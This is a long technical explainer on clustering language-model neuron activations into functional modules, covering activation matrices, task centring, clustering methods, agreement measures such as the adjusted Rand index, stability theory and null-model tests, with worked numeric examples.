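# Functional modules found by clustering language model activations, and whether they are stable across tasks

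## What a functional module is and how activations are clustered

A functional module of a language model is a group of its internal components that researchers claim work together on a job, such as translating or keeping track of open brackets in code. Researchers commonly look for modules by running the model on a large mix of prompts, recording how strongly each component responds to each prompt, and using a clustering algorithm to group components whose responses rise and fall together. This approach draws heavily on neuroscience, which has long divided the brain into areas by what they respond to.

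Definitions of a functional module vary in strictness. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, look for sets of neurons that are densely active together on samples with a common topic. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, require a double dissociation, the standard of proof in neuropsychology, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. A cluster can show dense shared activity without anyone having disabled it to see which functions are impaired. Until someone does, it is only a candidate module, because clustering algorithms return groups from almost any table of numbers, structured or not.

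### Neurons, attention heads and activations

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of identically designed layers. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer revises. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the tokens before it and carries over a weighted blend of their contents.

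The feed-forward part, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes it in two steps. First, a matrix multiplication lengthens the token's list of numbers, often fourfold, and a nonlinear function transforms each number separately. Then a second matrix multiplication returns the list to its original length. Each number in the lengthened list, after the nonlinear function, is the activation of one neuron.

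An activation is the number a component produces on a given input. A neuron produces one number per token, but an attention head produces a list of them. To cluster heads, researchers first have to reduce each list to a single number, such as its overall magnitude.

Papers use the word "neuron" for different things. Liu and colleagues use it for the numbers that come out of the MLP after the second multiplication. *FNF* (2026), a method for telling whether two models belong to the same family, takes its neuron signals from the output of each whole transformer block. Each of those output numbers combines contributions from thousands of hidden units, so groups of "neurons" in either work cannot be compared directly with groups of hidden units.

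### From prompts to a matrix

Running a model with N neurons on M prompts gives an activation matrix with N rows and M columns, in which the entry for neuron n and prompt m is how active that neuron was on that prompt. For a model with 30 layers of 10,000 neurons each, run on 5,000 prompts, the matrix has 1.5 billion entries. Researchers can cluster the rows to group neurons with similar activity across prompts, or the columns to group prompts that produce similar activity across neurons.

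A prompt usually contains many tokens, but each entry in the matrix holds only one number, so researchers must decide which tokens to use before clustering. They may use every token, only the last token before the answer, or only the answer's tokens. The last token's activations tend to reflect the coming prediction, while an average over the whole prompt tends to reflect vocabulary and subject matter. Averaging also hides brief activity. If a neuron fires strongly on only one bracket in a 500-token prompt, its average activation will be close to zero, but its maximum will be high.

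Signs cause a further difficulty. If a neuron gives +2 on one token and −2 on the next, its average is zero, the same as that of a neuron that did nothing. Yu and colleagues avoid the cancellation by averaging absolute values:

A(n,m) = (1/T) × Σ |a(n,m,t)|

Here a(n,m,t) is the activation of neuron n on token t of prompt m, and the sum runs over the prompt's T tokens. The drawback is that strong positive and strong negative activations are treated as the same, although they push the model's later computation in opposite directions.

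Neurons also differ greatly in their usual range, so the few with the largest values dominate any distance computed from raw activations. Yu and colleagues therefore also convert each neuron's activations to z-scores by subtracting the neuron's mean over all samples and dividing by its standard deviation. Scaling gives more weight to neurons with a small range, including those whose fluctuations are mostly noise. It also makes every z-score depend on the mix of prompts. For example, if a neuron has activation 5 on code and 0 on everything else, its z-score on a code prompt is 3 when a tenth of the prompts are code, but 1 when half are.

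Of these choices, pooling prompts from several tasks or text sources and analysing them as one dataset has the largest effect. Liu and colleagues pool news articles, encyclopedia entries, mathematics problems and code. Yu and colleagues draw a balanced sample from a large instruction dataset. With pooled data, researchers do not have to decide beforehand which tasks the model separates, and the groups can cut across task or source labels.

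The difficulty is that pooled data mix two reasons for neurons to look alike. Consider two invented neurons, each recorded on four mathematics prompts and four code prompts:

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 5, 6, 5, 6 |
| Neuron B | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 6, 6 |

The correlation between the two neurons is exactly zero within mathematics and within code, but it is 0.94 over all eight prompts because both neurons are more active on code. A clustering algorithm will therefore put them in one group. That may be useful for finding neurons that are more active on code, but it is poor evidence that the two work together. Their higher activity on code may also come from line breaks or prompt length and have little to do with programming. Subtracting each task's mean before clustering removes this shared difference between tasks and leaves only the co-activation within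 tasks, which can give different groups.

The proportion of columns from each task also matters. If one task supplies most of the columns, it accounts for most of the distance between any two rows, so distinctions that appear only in a rare task tend to disappear.

### Ways of grouping

With the matrix in hand, researchers choose among several families of method.

K-means needs the number of groups in advance. It places that many trial centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Different random starting centres can lead to different final groups.

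Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until a single tree joins them all. Cutting the tree at some height gives a set of groups, and a lower cut splits those groups into smaller ones without moving neurons from one group to another.

Co-clustering groups both the rows and the columns to find blocks in which a set of neurons is highly active on a set of prompts. Yu and colleagues' algorithm alternates between reassigning neurons with the prompt groups fixed and reassigning prompts with the neuron groups fixed.

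Community detection works on a graph in which each neuron is a node, and two nodes are linked more strongly the more similar their activations are. The algorithm searches for groups of nodes that are more strongly linked to each other than expected from the number and strength of all their links.

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats the recorded activations as sums of a smaller number of hidden signals and tries to recover signals that are as statistically independent as possible. Each signal has a weight for every neuron, and the neurons whose weights pass a threshold form what Liu and colleagues call a functional network.

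K-means, a cut tree and the usual forms of co-clustering and community detection put every neuron in exactly one group, even if it fits nowhere or serves two purposes. ICA allows a neuron to belong to several groups or none, depending on how many signals it passes the threshold for. Yu and colleagues say they assign each neuron to one module to simplify the problem. They treat that module as the neuron's primary function and leave its other involvements to a later analysis. Liu and colleagues instead assume that one neuron takes part in several modules at once. Because a partition can't contain overlapping modules, the lack of overlap is not evidence that the model keeps its functions separate.

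### Recurring membership and use by a single task

Writers on modules often treat two questions as one. The first is whether clustering groups the same components together again when the prompts, random seed or number of clusters changes. The second is whether the group is active on, or needed for, one task and little else. The answers are independent, as four invented groups of 400 neurons illustrate.

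| Does membership recur? | Does one task use it? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Twenty fresh samples of prompts give nearly the same neurons. They are active on chess notation and almost silent elsewhere, and removing them harms only chess. |
| Yes | No | Nearly the same neurons come back every time. They are active wherever a quotation is still open, in news, fiction and code alike. |
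| No | Yes | Every run yields a group active only on Latin, but each run draws a different 400 from several thousand neurons that respond to Latin. |
| No | No | One run joins neurons with weak activity on everything, and the next scatters them over six groups. |

Every run produces a "Latin module", but the neurons in it change from run to run, so a reader who sees only the names will wrongly conclude that the module is stable.

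To test whether a group recurs, a researcher has to repeat the clustering and compare the lists of members, correcting for chance agreement. To test whether the group is used for only one task, the researcher has to measure its activity on other tasks. A list of the prompts that activate the group most strongly is not enough, because it doesn't show how active the group is on other prompts. A group may also be active on a task without being necessary for it, since removing the group may make no difference if other components do the same work.

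### Where the practice came from

The practice of clustering units and then switching off the clusters took shape in a 2019 study by Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues. They experimented on a small recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another from moment to moment, and the study did not involve language. In the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019), Yang explains that the team wanted to understand why the brain has multiple areas, because they suspected that many tasks require specialised parts.

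The network had 256 recurrent units and learned 20 short tasks like those laboratories give to monkeys. One family of tasks required it to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and another, the "Anti" tasks, in the opposite direction. Others required it to pick the stronger of two stimuli, remember a stimulus over a delay, or judge whether two stimuli matched. A separate input specified the current task, and training mixed all the tasks.

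Yang and colleagues clustered units by how much their activity varied with the stimulus in each task, rather than by their raw activations. For each unit and task, they ran the network through many stimulus conditions, computed the variance of the unit's activity across those conditions at each moment, and averaged it over time. They called the result task variance. It is zero for a unit whose activity does not depend on the stimulus during the task, however active the unit is. Each unit had a profile of 20 task variances, one per task, which they divided by the largest value so that every profile peaked at 1. They then applied k-means to the profiles, tried every number of clusters from 2 to 30, and chose about 15, which best separated distances within clusters from distances between them.

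This matrix has one column per task, whereas the matrices in later work on language models have one per prompt. Because each column is a labelled task, each cluster is by definition a set of units with a similar pattern of use across tasks. This does not guarantee that the clusters matter to performance, so the team tested that by lesioning one cluster at a time. They set its outgoing connections to zero and measured performance on all 20 tasks again. One cluster was specialised for the Anti tasks, and two others were specialised for decisions about the first and second kinds of stimulus, respectively. Another served both immediate decisions and decisions that required memory.

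Most clusters were tied to a process shared by several tasks rather than to a single task. Yang and colleagues also found the results robust across independently trained networks. A given unit in one network has no counterpart in another, so this means that the same kinds of cluster appeared in each network. That is a looser sense of recurrence than in repeated clustering of one model.

Later work used a similar method. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* compares units by the same variance measure and silences clusters labelled as shared or as specialised for one type of choice. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* also runs the reverse test, keeping only one cluster active. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) studies weights rather than units, in a small feed-forward network trained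 on five arithmetic tasks such as a+b and a(a+b). Some groups of weights serve one task and others serve several. Groups are shared more broadly in early layers and are more specialised in deep ones, and this pattern recurs across independently trained networks.

The 2019 results also depended on how the networks were built and trained. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input, affected the number of clusters more than any other setting. Two of the functions, ReLU and softplus, never go below zero and grow without limit, and more than 80% of the networks that used them had more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks that used tanh, which levels off at −1 and +1, or a version of it cut off at zero, had two clusters. Two was the lowest number the search allowed, so this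 result is better read as a lack of clear clusters than as evidence of two modules. Yang and colleagues also found that when networks learned tasks one after another, with a technique that protects old learning, more units took part in both of the tasks compared.

Yang and colleagues did not explain the effect of the activation function. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) finds a related contrast in a much simpler classification task with four groups of inputs. About half the ReLU units came to respond mainly to one group, while tanh units did not. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) propose an explanation in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They trained networks on 15 tasks, split each task into periods such as stimulus, memory and response, and applied hierarchical clustering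 to both units and periods. They argue that computations that might interfere with each other need separate directions in the space of activity, and that when units can take only positive values and training penalises activity, the separate directions that incur the smallest penalty are the units themselves. This account does not easily explain why the version of tanh cut off at zero, which is also never negative, clustered poorly in the 2019 networks.

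Driscoll and colleagues interpret tanh networks as having clusters that do not line up with single units. For example, if one task depends on the sum of two units' activations and another on their difference, both units take part in both tasks, so no grouping of units can separate the tasks. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them completely by giving each task its own axis.

Saha and colleagues tested the idea directly on one pair of tasks, Anti and a choice between two stimuli. They scored how much removing each part harmed its own task while sparing the other. In a tanh network, the score was 0.00 for groups of single units, 0.37 after a learned rotation and 0.47 after a more flexible linear transformation. In a softplus network, groups of single units reached 0.59 without any transformation. The transformations were fitted using the task labels, so these results show that a separation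 exists but not that an unsupervised method would find it.

In the same work, Saha and colleagues also look for separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in small language models. One measure was how much better the grammar subspace was than the meaning subspace at retrieving sentences of the same grammatical form. On this measure, the best sorting of single coordinates scored 0.33, a rotation scored 0.85, and the flexible transformation scored 0.94. The evidence from language models rests on retrieval, and they name behavioural tests as a natural next step.

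## What repeated clustering and comparison with chance can show

Two runs of a clustering algorithm rarely return exactly the same groups, even on the same model. To claim that a module recurs, researchers need to measure how well two partitions agree and compare that with the agreement expected if the partitions were unrelated.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two partitions is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of neurons. Two partitions agree on a pair if both put the two neurons in the same group or both put them in different groups. The plain Rand index is the share of all pairs on which the partitions agree.

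Suppose one run splits six neurons into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and another splits them into {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. Six neurons form 15 pairs. Both runs put the same four pairs together (1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6) and keep the same six pairs apart, so the Rand index, the share of pairs on which the runs agree, is 10/15, or 0.67. But assigning the neurons at random to groups of these sizes gives 0.51 on average. The plain index is almost useless with many groups, because two unrelated partitions will each keep most pairs apart. For thousands of neurons in 20 equal groups, such partitions agree on about 90% of pairs.

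The ARI subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that both partitions put in the same cluster. If the first partition puts A of the N pairs in the same cluster and the second puts B, then E = A × B / N is the value of S expected by chance, and M = (A + B) / 2 is the value S would have if the partitions were identical. In the example, S = 4, A = 6, B = 7 and N = 15, so E = 2.8, M = 6.5 and the ARI is (S − E) / (M − E) = 1.2 / 3.7, or about 0.32. An ARI of 1 means the partitions are identical, 0 means they agree as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less than that.

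The standard ARI formula defines chance using random partitions with the same number of groups, of the same sizes, as the real ones. This does not quite match k-means, which fixes the number of groups but lets their sizes vary. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, derived versions of the index for random partitions whose group numbers and sizes vary. They found that the choice of random model can drastically change which pairs of clusterings rank as most similar. An ARI is therefore easiest to interpret next to other ARIs computed with the same random model.

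Large groups also dominate the ARI, because the number of pairs grows with the square of a group's size. If a first run finds modules of 1,000, 1,000 and 50 neurons, and a second run keeps both large modules but divides the 50 neurons evenly between them, the ARI is 0.95 even though the small module has vanished. For a claim about one module, a better measure is its overlap with the most similar group in the other run, which is the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either. This also works for groups that share neurons, such as the functional networks of Liu and colleagues, which the ARI can't handle. The overlap must also be compared with chance, since two random draws of 400 neurons from 4,000 share 40 on average, an overlap of about 5%.

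### What to vary between runs

Von Luxburg (2010) sets out the general procedure in *Clustering stability*. Researchers make several altered copies of the data, cluster each copy, compute the distance between every pair of results, and average the distances. To measure the distance between two results, she favours matching up their groups as well as possible, then taking the share of items whose labels still differ. In the example with six neurons, only neuron 3 still has a different label, so the distance is 1/6.

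What this average means depends on what changes from run to run.

| What changes | What agreement between the runs supports |
|---|---|
| Random seed of the algorithm | The search reaches much the same solution from different starting points. |
| Sample of prompts, with the same sources in the same proportions | The groups do not depend on which prompts happened to be drawn. |
| Prompt mix | The groups do not depend on how common each task is. |
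| One entire task left out | That task alone does not hold the groups together. |
| Number of clusters | The groups persist, or split cleanly, at a finer or coarser scale. |
| Clustering method | The groups do not depend on one algorithm's idea of a cluster. |
| Model | Similar kinds of group arise in other models or training runs. |

Changing the random seed is the easiest of these tests to run but also the weakest, because the data stay the same and any quirk of the prompt sample affects every run. Standard hierarchical clustering has no random start, so it gives the same result every time on any data, including noise.

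Changing the prompts is a more demanding test, but the size of the change matters. Von Luxburg writes that too large a change destroys the structure researchers hope to find, while too small a change makes the clusters trivially stable. Two random subsamples that each contain 80% of the prompts share, on average, 80% of their prompts. Two disjoint halves share none, so agreement between them is stronger evidence of stability, although near-copies of the same prompt in both halves would weaken it.

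When a module disappears after researchers leave out a task, the interpretation depends on how specialised the module is. A module that is active only on chess should still appear when researchers remove the French prompts, but without the chess prompts the data contain almost nothing to identify it. Its disappearance in that case is expected and does not count against its recurrence on the full set of prompts. A module that tracks open quotations, however, should still appear when any one type of text is removed.

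When two runs produce different numbers of clusters, the ARI can be low even if the clusters are perfectly consistent. For example, if one run finds 12 equal groups and another splits each of them exactly in half, the ARI is only about 0.65, although no neuron has moved from one of the original 12 groups to another. Researchers can instead check whether each small group lies inside one large group.

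To compare separately trained models, researchers must either match the neurons first, for example by their activations on the same prompts, or compare only the kinds of groups that appear, as Yang and colleagues did.

Instability also rises with the number of clusters, even on data without clusters. Von Luxburg describes two corrections, which divide the instability by its value either on data without group structure or after randomly permuting the cluster labels. In her experience the correction often makes no difference, and she reports that nobody had thoroughly compared the many versions of the procedure. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that clusters were "stable" unless it specifies the perturbation, the distance measure and the baseline.

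### How the prompt mix moves a boundary

The prompt mix is worth testing separately because it changes the similarities the clustering algorithm starts from. This effect follows from the law of total covariance.

Write each neuron's activation on a prompt as its average for that prompt's task plus a deviation from that average. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their overall means. Multiplying out the two sums gives a product of task averages, a product of deviations, and two cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because deviations within a task always average to zero. This leaves:

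pooled covariance = average within-task covariance + covariance of the task means

The first part measures whether the neurons' activations rise and fall together from one prompt to the next within a task. The second measures whether the neurons are more active on the same tasks. Each task counts in proportion to its share of the prompts.

The correlation between two neurons can change with the mix of tasks even if the neurons themselves do not. Suppose neurons X and Y are independent within each task, have variance 1 there, and have mean activation 0 in task A and 2 in task B. If a share p of the prompts comes from task B, the covariance of the task means is p(1 − p) times the product of the two neurons' differences in mean between tasks. In an even mix, this covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. Each neuron's pooled variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so the correlation is 1/2, or 0.50. In a 90/10 mix, the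 covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.36, and the correlation is 0.36/1.36, or 0.26. Centring by task, which subtracts each neuron's average for each task, reduces the correlation to 0 in both mixes.

Now add neuron Z, which has a mean of 0 in both tasks, a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.4 with X within each task.

| Data | Correlation of X with Y | Correlation of X with Z |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0.50 | 0.28 |
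| 90/10 mix | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Centred by task | 0 | 0.40 |

In the even mix, X is closer to Y than to Z, so an algorithm that merges the most similar neurons first will join X and Y. In the 90/10 mix, it will join X and Z. The pairing changes when the rarer task supplies about 14% of the prompts. Adding more code to the dataset can therefore move a neuron from one cluster to another. Converting activations to z-scores does not prevent this, because a correlation already adjusts for each neuron's overall spread.

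Brain researchers face the same problem. If two regions both become more active during a task, their recorded activity will correlate even if they never exchange a signal. *Measuring functional connectivity using MEG*, a study of magnetic recordings from the brain, warns that an apparent increase in connectivity could come entirely from task-driven changes in separate regions. *The Brain’s Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior* estimates the average response to each task and removes it before computing correlations, to separate regions that interact from regions that are merely active at the same time.

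Centring changes what clustering can find, though, and is not always more useful. Suppose that 300 neurons switch on whenever a model translates and stay at a steady level throughout. Their shared preference for translation would make them a task-specific module, but centring removes it and leaves only small fluctuations to cluster. Pooled data are therefore better suited to finding neurons that serve the same tasks, and centred data to finding neurons that vary together during a task. If a group appears in both analyses, that is evidence that its neurons do both.

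Centring also depends on the task labels. If "code" covers both Python and SQL, two neurons that respond more strongly to Python than to SQL will still correlate after centring on code as a whole. The prompt mix can also affect correlations after centring. Suppose each of two neurons has the same mean and variance in both tasks, but their correlation is +0.6 in task A and −0.6 in task B. With an even mix of prompts, their overall correlation is 0. If 90% of the prompts come from task A, it is 0.48, with or without centring. Clustering each task separately would reveal the reversal.

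### Why a stable cluster may not be a real group

Groups can survive every change of seed and sample even when the data contain no separate groups. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) proves this for a broad class of algorithms that look for the partition that minimizes an objective function. K-means, which minimizes the average squared distance from each point to the nearest centre, belongs to this class if it finds its true optimum. An algorithm is stable in this sense if the difference between its results on two independent samples shrinks to zero as the samples grow.

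Their main theorem says that an algorithm of this kind is stable whenever a single partition has the lowest cost for the whole population. On a large sample, the costs are close to their population values, so the algorithm chooses a partition close to the best one. Its choices on two large samples are therefore close to each other. The proof does not require the best partition to follow gaps in the data.

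K-means can give stable results even when the data has no clusters. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, its one best solution is to cut the interval into k equal slices, where k is the number of clusters. It is therefore stable for every k. Similarly, if neurons' activity profiles ran smoothly from "responds to single words" to "responds to whole paragraphs", k-means would cut this range in nearly the same places each time and return stable modules with no natural boundaries between them.

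A stable clustering can also have the wrong number of clusters. Ben-David and colleagues consider points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, which form two obvious groups. With three clusters, k-means has to split one interval. Splitting either one gives the same total squared distance, so the interval it splits varies from sample to sample. If one interval has slightly more weight than the other, splitting the heavier one becomes the single best choice, and k-means is stable even though three is still the wrong number.

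In this theory, the samples consist of the objects being clustered, but studies of language models usually keep the neurons fixed and draw new samples of prompts. The argument still applies because, with enough prompts, the distances between neurons settle at fixed values. If one partition is best for those distances, every large sample of prompts will lead to it.

Von Luxburg later qualified this conclusion. The theorem assumes an algorithm that always finds the best solution, but real k-means often stops at a solution that is only better than its close neighbours. She distinguishes jittering, in which cluster boundaries shift slightly from sample to sample, from jumping, in which different random starts lead to quite different solutions. She expects jumping to matter more in practice, and it carries information about the number of clusters. With two well-separated, bell-shaped clusters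 and three centres, k-means splits one cluster in about half the runs and the other in the rest, provided that each cluster receives at least one starting centre. With two centres, one starting in each cluster, the solution is stable.

Instability can be a sign of too many clusters. If there are too few, von Luxburg finds that the clustering can be stable or unstable, depending on small details of the data. These results apply only to compact, well-separated clusters, and to on the order of 10 clusters rather than 100, so they give little support to a search for several hundred modules.

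Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that the share of data in a narrow band around the cluster boundaries sets an upper limit on instability. Boundaries that run through nearly empty regions therefore give stable results. Ben-David and von Luxburg also built examples in which a stable boundary runs through a crowded region, though von Luxburg considers those examples artificial. For neurons, it is easy to check how crowded the boundaries are by counting how many neurons lie almost as close to a second cluster centre as to their own.

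### Many near-equal answers in community detection

Community detection has a related difficulty. The most common method, modularity maximisation, gives each partition of a graph a score:

Q = Σ [ e(i)/m − (d(i)/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the graph, e(i) is the number of links inside module i, and d(i) is the number of link ends attached to its nodes. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the module if the links were rewired at random while every node kept its number of links.

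*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) showed that a graph typically has a huge number of partitions whose modularity score, Q, is close to the highest. If a graph consists of k similar groups with few links between them, wrongly merging two groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least 2^(k−1) such mergers and combinations of mergers, or more than 500,000 for 20 groups. Finding the single best partition gets harder as a graph becomes more modular.

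The wrong partition sometimes has a higher modularity score. In a ring of 24 tight groups of five nodes, with one link between neighbouring groups, treating each group as a module scores 0.867, and merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores 0.871. Some versions of modularity maximization add a parameter that favours larger or smaller modules. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) finds that this does not solve the problem, because the method tends both to merge small groups and to break up large ones, and no setting of the parameter seems to prevent both.

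Good and colleagues then tested whether partitions with nearly equal scores differ in ways that matter. They sampled high-scoring partitions of a bacterium's 482-node chemical reaction network. Merging everything outside the nine largest modules into one group removed only 0.05% of the average distance between partitions, so little of the disagreement was about the small modules. The same merging removed 13% in a random graph whose nodes had the same numbers of links. Disagreement about the two largest modules alone accounted for almost half the distance.

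Good and colleagues also compared Louvain, a fast and popular algorithm, with a slower, broader search. Louvain's partitions were much more alike. The average density of links within modules had a standard deviation of 0.095 across Louvain's partitions, against 0.223 for the slower search. High agreement between repeated Louvain runs may therefore partly reflect how the algorithm searches, as well as the structure of the graph. Graphs of neuron correlations are usually dense and weighted, and they expect most graphs of this kind to have even more solutions that score almost equally well.

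Researchers can combine many high-scoring partitions. For every pair of neurons, they can record the share of runs that put the two in the same group. They then report only the cores that nearly always stay together, and leave neurons that move between groups unassigned. This method works only if the runs cover the full range of good solutions, which a narrow search would miss.

A high modularity score alone does not show that a graph has real modules. Maximum modularity tends to rise with the size of a graph and the number of its modules, and even random graphs have a maximum above zero. A score of 0.6 for a graph of neurons means little without scores from the same procedure on suitable random graphs.

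### Building null models

A null model makes comparison with chance explicit. Researchers choose a statistic, such as the average correlation within groups or the average ARI between runs. They then produce artificial data that lack the structure in question, and repeat the entire analysis on them, including any scaling and the choice of the number of clusters. After B repetitions, the p-value is:

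p = (1 + number of null results at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this kind of test for explanations of neural networks in general. It notes that adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen significance level. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.05 with 19 null runs and 0.001 with 999.

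When making the artificial data, the important decision is which properties of the real data to keep. The simplest method shuffles each neuron's activations across prompts, independently of the other neurons. This keeps each neuron's values, and therefore how often it is active, but removes any relation to other neurons. If the real groups score higher than groups from this null model, at least some of the neurons are related. This test is easy to pass, since a shared response to long prompts or to French would be enough.

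A stricter method shuffles each neuron's activations only among prompts from the same task. This preserves the neuron's average for every task and removes only the co-activation within tasks, so the test can reject the claim that the groups come from task preferences alone. In the invented example of neurons A and B, the correlation of 0.94 came entirely from their shared preference for code. Only about one in a hundred shuffles over all prompts gives a correlation that high, which looks like good evidence of a relationship, but three quarters of the shuffles within tasks do.

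Neither shuffle keeps the number of neurons that are active on each prompt. If some prompts excite nearly every neuron, this alone will create correlations. For data reduced to "active" or "not active", a third method deals with the problem by swapping:

1. Pick two neurons and two prompts such that the first neuron is active only on the first prompt and the second neuron only on the second.
2. Exchange the two, so that each neuron is now active on the other prompt.
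3. Repeat until the original pattern is thoroughly mixed.

After the swaps, every neuron is active on as many prompts as before, and every prompt has as many active neurons. Groups that exceed what this null model produces therefore do not result merely from some neurons being active on many prompts or some prompts activating many neurons. Swapping only between prompts from the same task also controls for how often each neuron is active on each task. *What does the mean mean?* uses a looser version for brain recordings, which keeps the total number of nerve impulses in each simulated response and distributes them at random in proportion to each neuron's average activity.

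When the columns of the matrix are consecutive tokens, neighbouring values resemble each other, and ordinary shuffling destroys that smoothness. Two smooth signals can correlate fairly strongly even when they are unrelated, so shuffled data underestimate the correlation expected by chance. *Modular co-organization of functional connectivity and scale-free dynamics in the human brain* instead shifts each signal by a random amount and wraps the end round to the beginning, which breaks the alignment between signals but keeps almost all of the order within each one.

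These null models differ in what they can rule out:

| Null model | What it keeps | Claim it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle over all prompts | Each neuron's values | The neurons are unrelated. |
| Shuffle within tasks | Each neuron's values in each task | The groups come only from task preferences. |
| Swap active entries | How often each neuron is active, and how many are active on each prompt | The groups come only from busy neurons and busy prompts. |
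| Shift along the text | Each neuron's values and smoothness | The groups come only from chance alignment of smooth signals. |
| Randomise the model's weights | The prompts and the architecture | The groups would appear without training. |

If a null model is too weak, patterns reach significance too easily. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* reports that, in recordings from behaving monkeys, null models with simple assumptions yield more significant patterns, in part because they ignore how firing rates change with the experimental condition. Clustering activations from prompts pooled across tasks carries the same risk if the null model ignores how activations change with the task.

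A null model can also preserve too much of the data's structure to test a clustering. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* uses a method by Elsayed and Cunningham that generates artificial recordings with the same averages and the same correlations across neurons, time and conditions as the real ones. This method is useful because, as *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains, ordinary shuffles keep either the correlations between neurons or their smoothness over time, but not both. But if a clustering is based on correlations, data with the same correlations give nearly the same groups, so the test can't show whether the groups are genuine or spurious. It can only show whether the population's activity has structure beyond pairwise correlations, such as a whole group switching on at once.

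These shuffles also can't rule out a smooth gradient that k-means divides in the same places each time. Correlations in the real data can produce either a gradient or separate groups, and both cluster better than shuffled data. To distinguish the two, researchers can draw artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same overall spread and direction as the real profiles, then cluster them. If the artificial neurons form equally tight and stable groups, the real clusters provide no evidence of gaps between groups.

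Another test compares the clusters with those from a randomised model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several versions: new random weights throughout, new weights in one block, partly trained models, and random rotations of the internal representations. A model with random weights still responds differently to different words, so clusters of its neurons may follow language or topic. If trained and random models give equally clear clusters, the prompts and the architecture are enough to explain them. Rotation tests whether single neurons matter at all. They may not, since Saha and colleagues found separate functions in their tanh networks only after changing the axes.

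Null models can also test whether a single neuron belongs to a group. *Test Statistics for the Identification of Assembly Neurons in Parallel Spike Trains* replaces one neuron's record with an artificial one, leaves the others unchanged, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this 1,000 times for each neuron. Applied to a module, this test would separate members with a demonstrable link to the rest from those included only because the algorithm must assign every neuron to a module. With thousands of neurons, researchers would also need to correct for the number of tests, since about 50 of every 1,000 unrelated neurons would pass at a threshold of 0.05.

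### Comparing clusters with random groups

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) made an early and careful comparison with chance, though they studied image classifiers rather than language models. They linked a network's units by either connection strength or the correlation of their activations, then divided the resulting graph into 16 clusters for small networks and 32 for large ones. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, leaving the data unchanged.

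They measured each piece's importance and coherence. Importance was the accuracy the network lost when they disabled the piece. Coherence was how far the piece's units responded to the same thing, and they measured it in several ways. One measure was the difference in accuracy loss between the image classes most and least affected by disabling the piece. Another was how strongly a single artificial image could excite all the piece's units at once.

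Two statistics summarise the comparisons. The first, the "Fisher statistic", is the average of −log p over the pieces of the network, where p is a piece's rank among the random groups and is low if the piece beat most of them. It is 0.98 if the pieces are no different from random groups. It is very sensitive to a few exceptional pieces. For example, if two pieces in ten beat all 19 random groups and the other eight fall near the middle, it is about 1.25. The second, the effect measure, compares the typical piece with the average random group on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means no difference.

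The results for whole-network clusters found from activations show why both are necessary. Each cell gives the Fisher statistic first and the effect measure second.

| Network and images | Loss of accuracy | Gap between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 1.46; 0.88 | 1.00; 0.65 | 1.34; 1.02 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.40; 0.93 | 0.97; 0.68 | 2.34; 1.33 |
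| VGG-16, ImageNet (large photographs) | 1.89; 1.13 | 0.63; 0.86 | 1.82; 1.07 |

In the first two networks, unusually many pieces were important, but the typical piece was slightly less important than a random group. Reporting only the Fisher statistic would make the clusters look more important than most of them were. In VGG-16, unusually many pieces were important, and the typical piece was also more important than a random group.

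The gap between classes matters most for judging whether modules are task-specific. Hod and colleagues found almost no evidence that the pieces specialised in particular classes, and by the effect measure they were less class-specific than random groups. The pieces did respond coherently to visual features, so the clustering had grouped units that belonged together, although the groups did not match the task's labels. Clusters based on weights did about as well overall as clusters based on activations, and results on the smaller networks were similar with 8 or 12 clusters.

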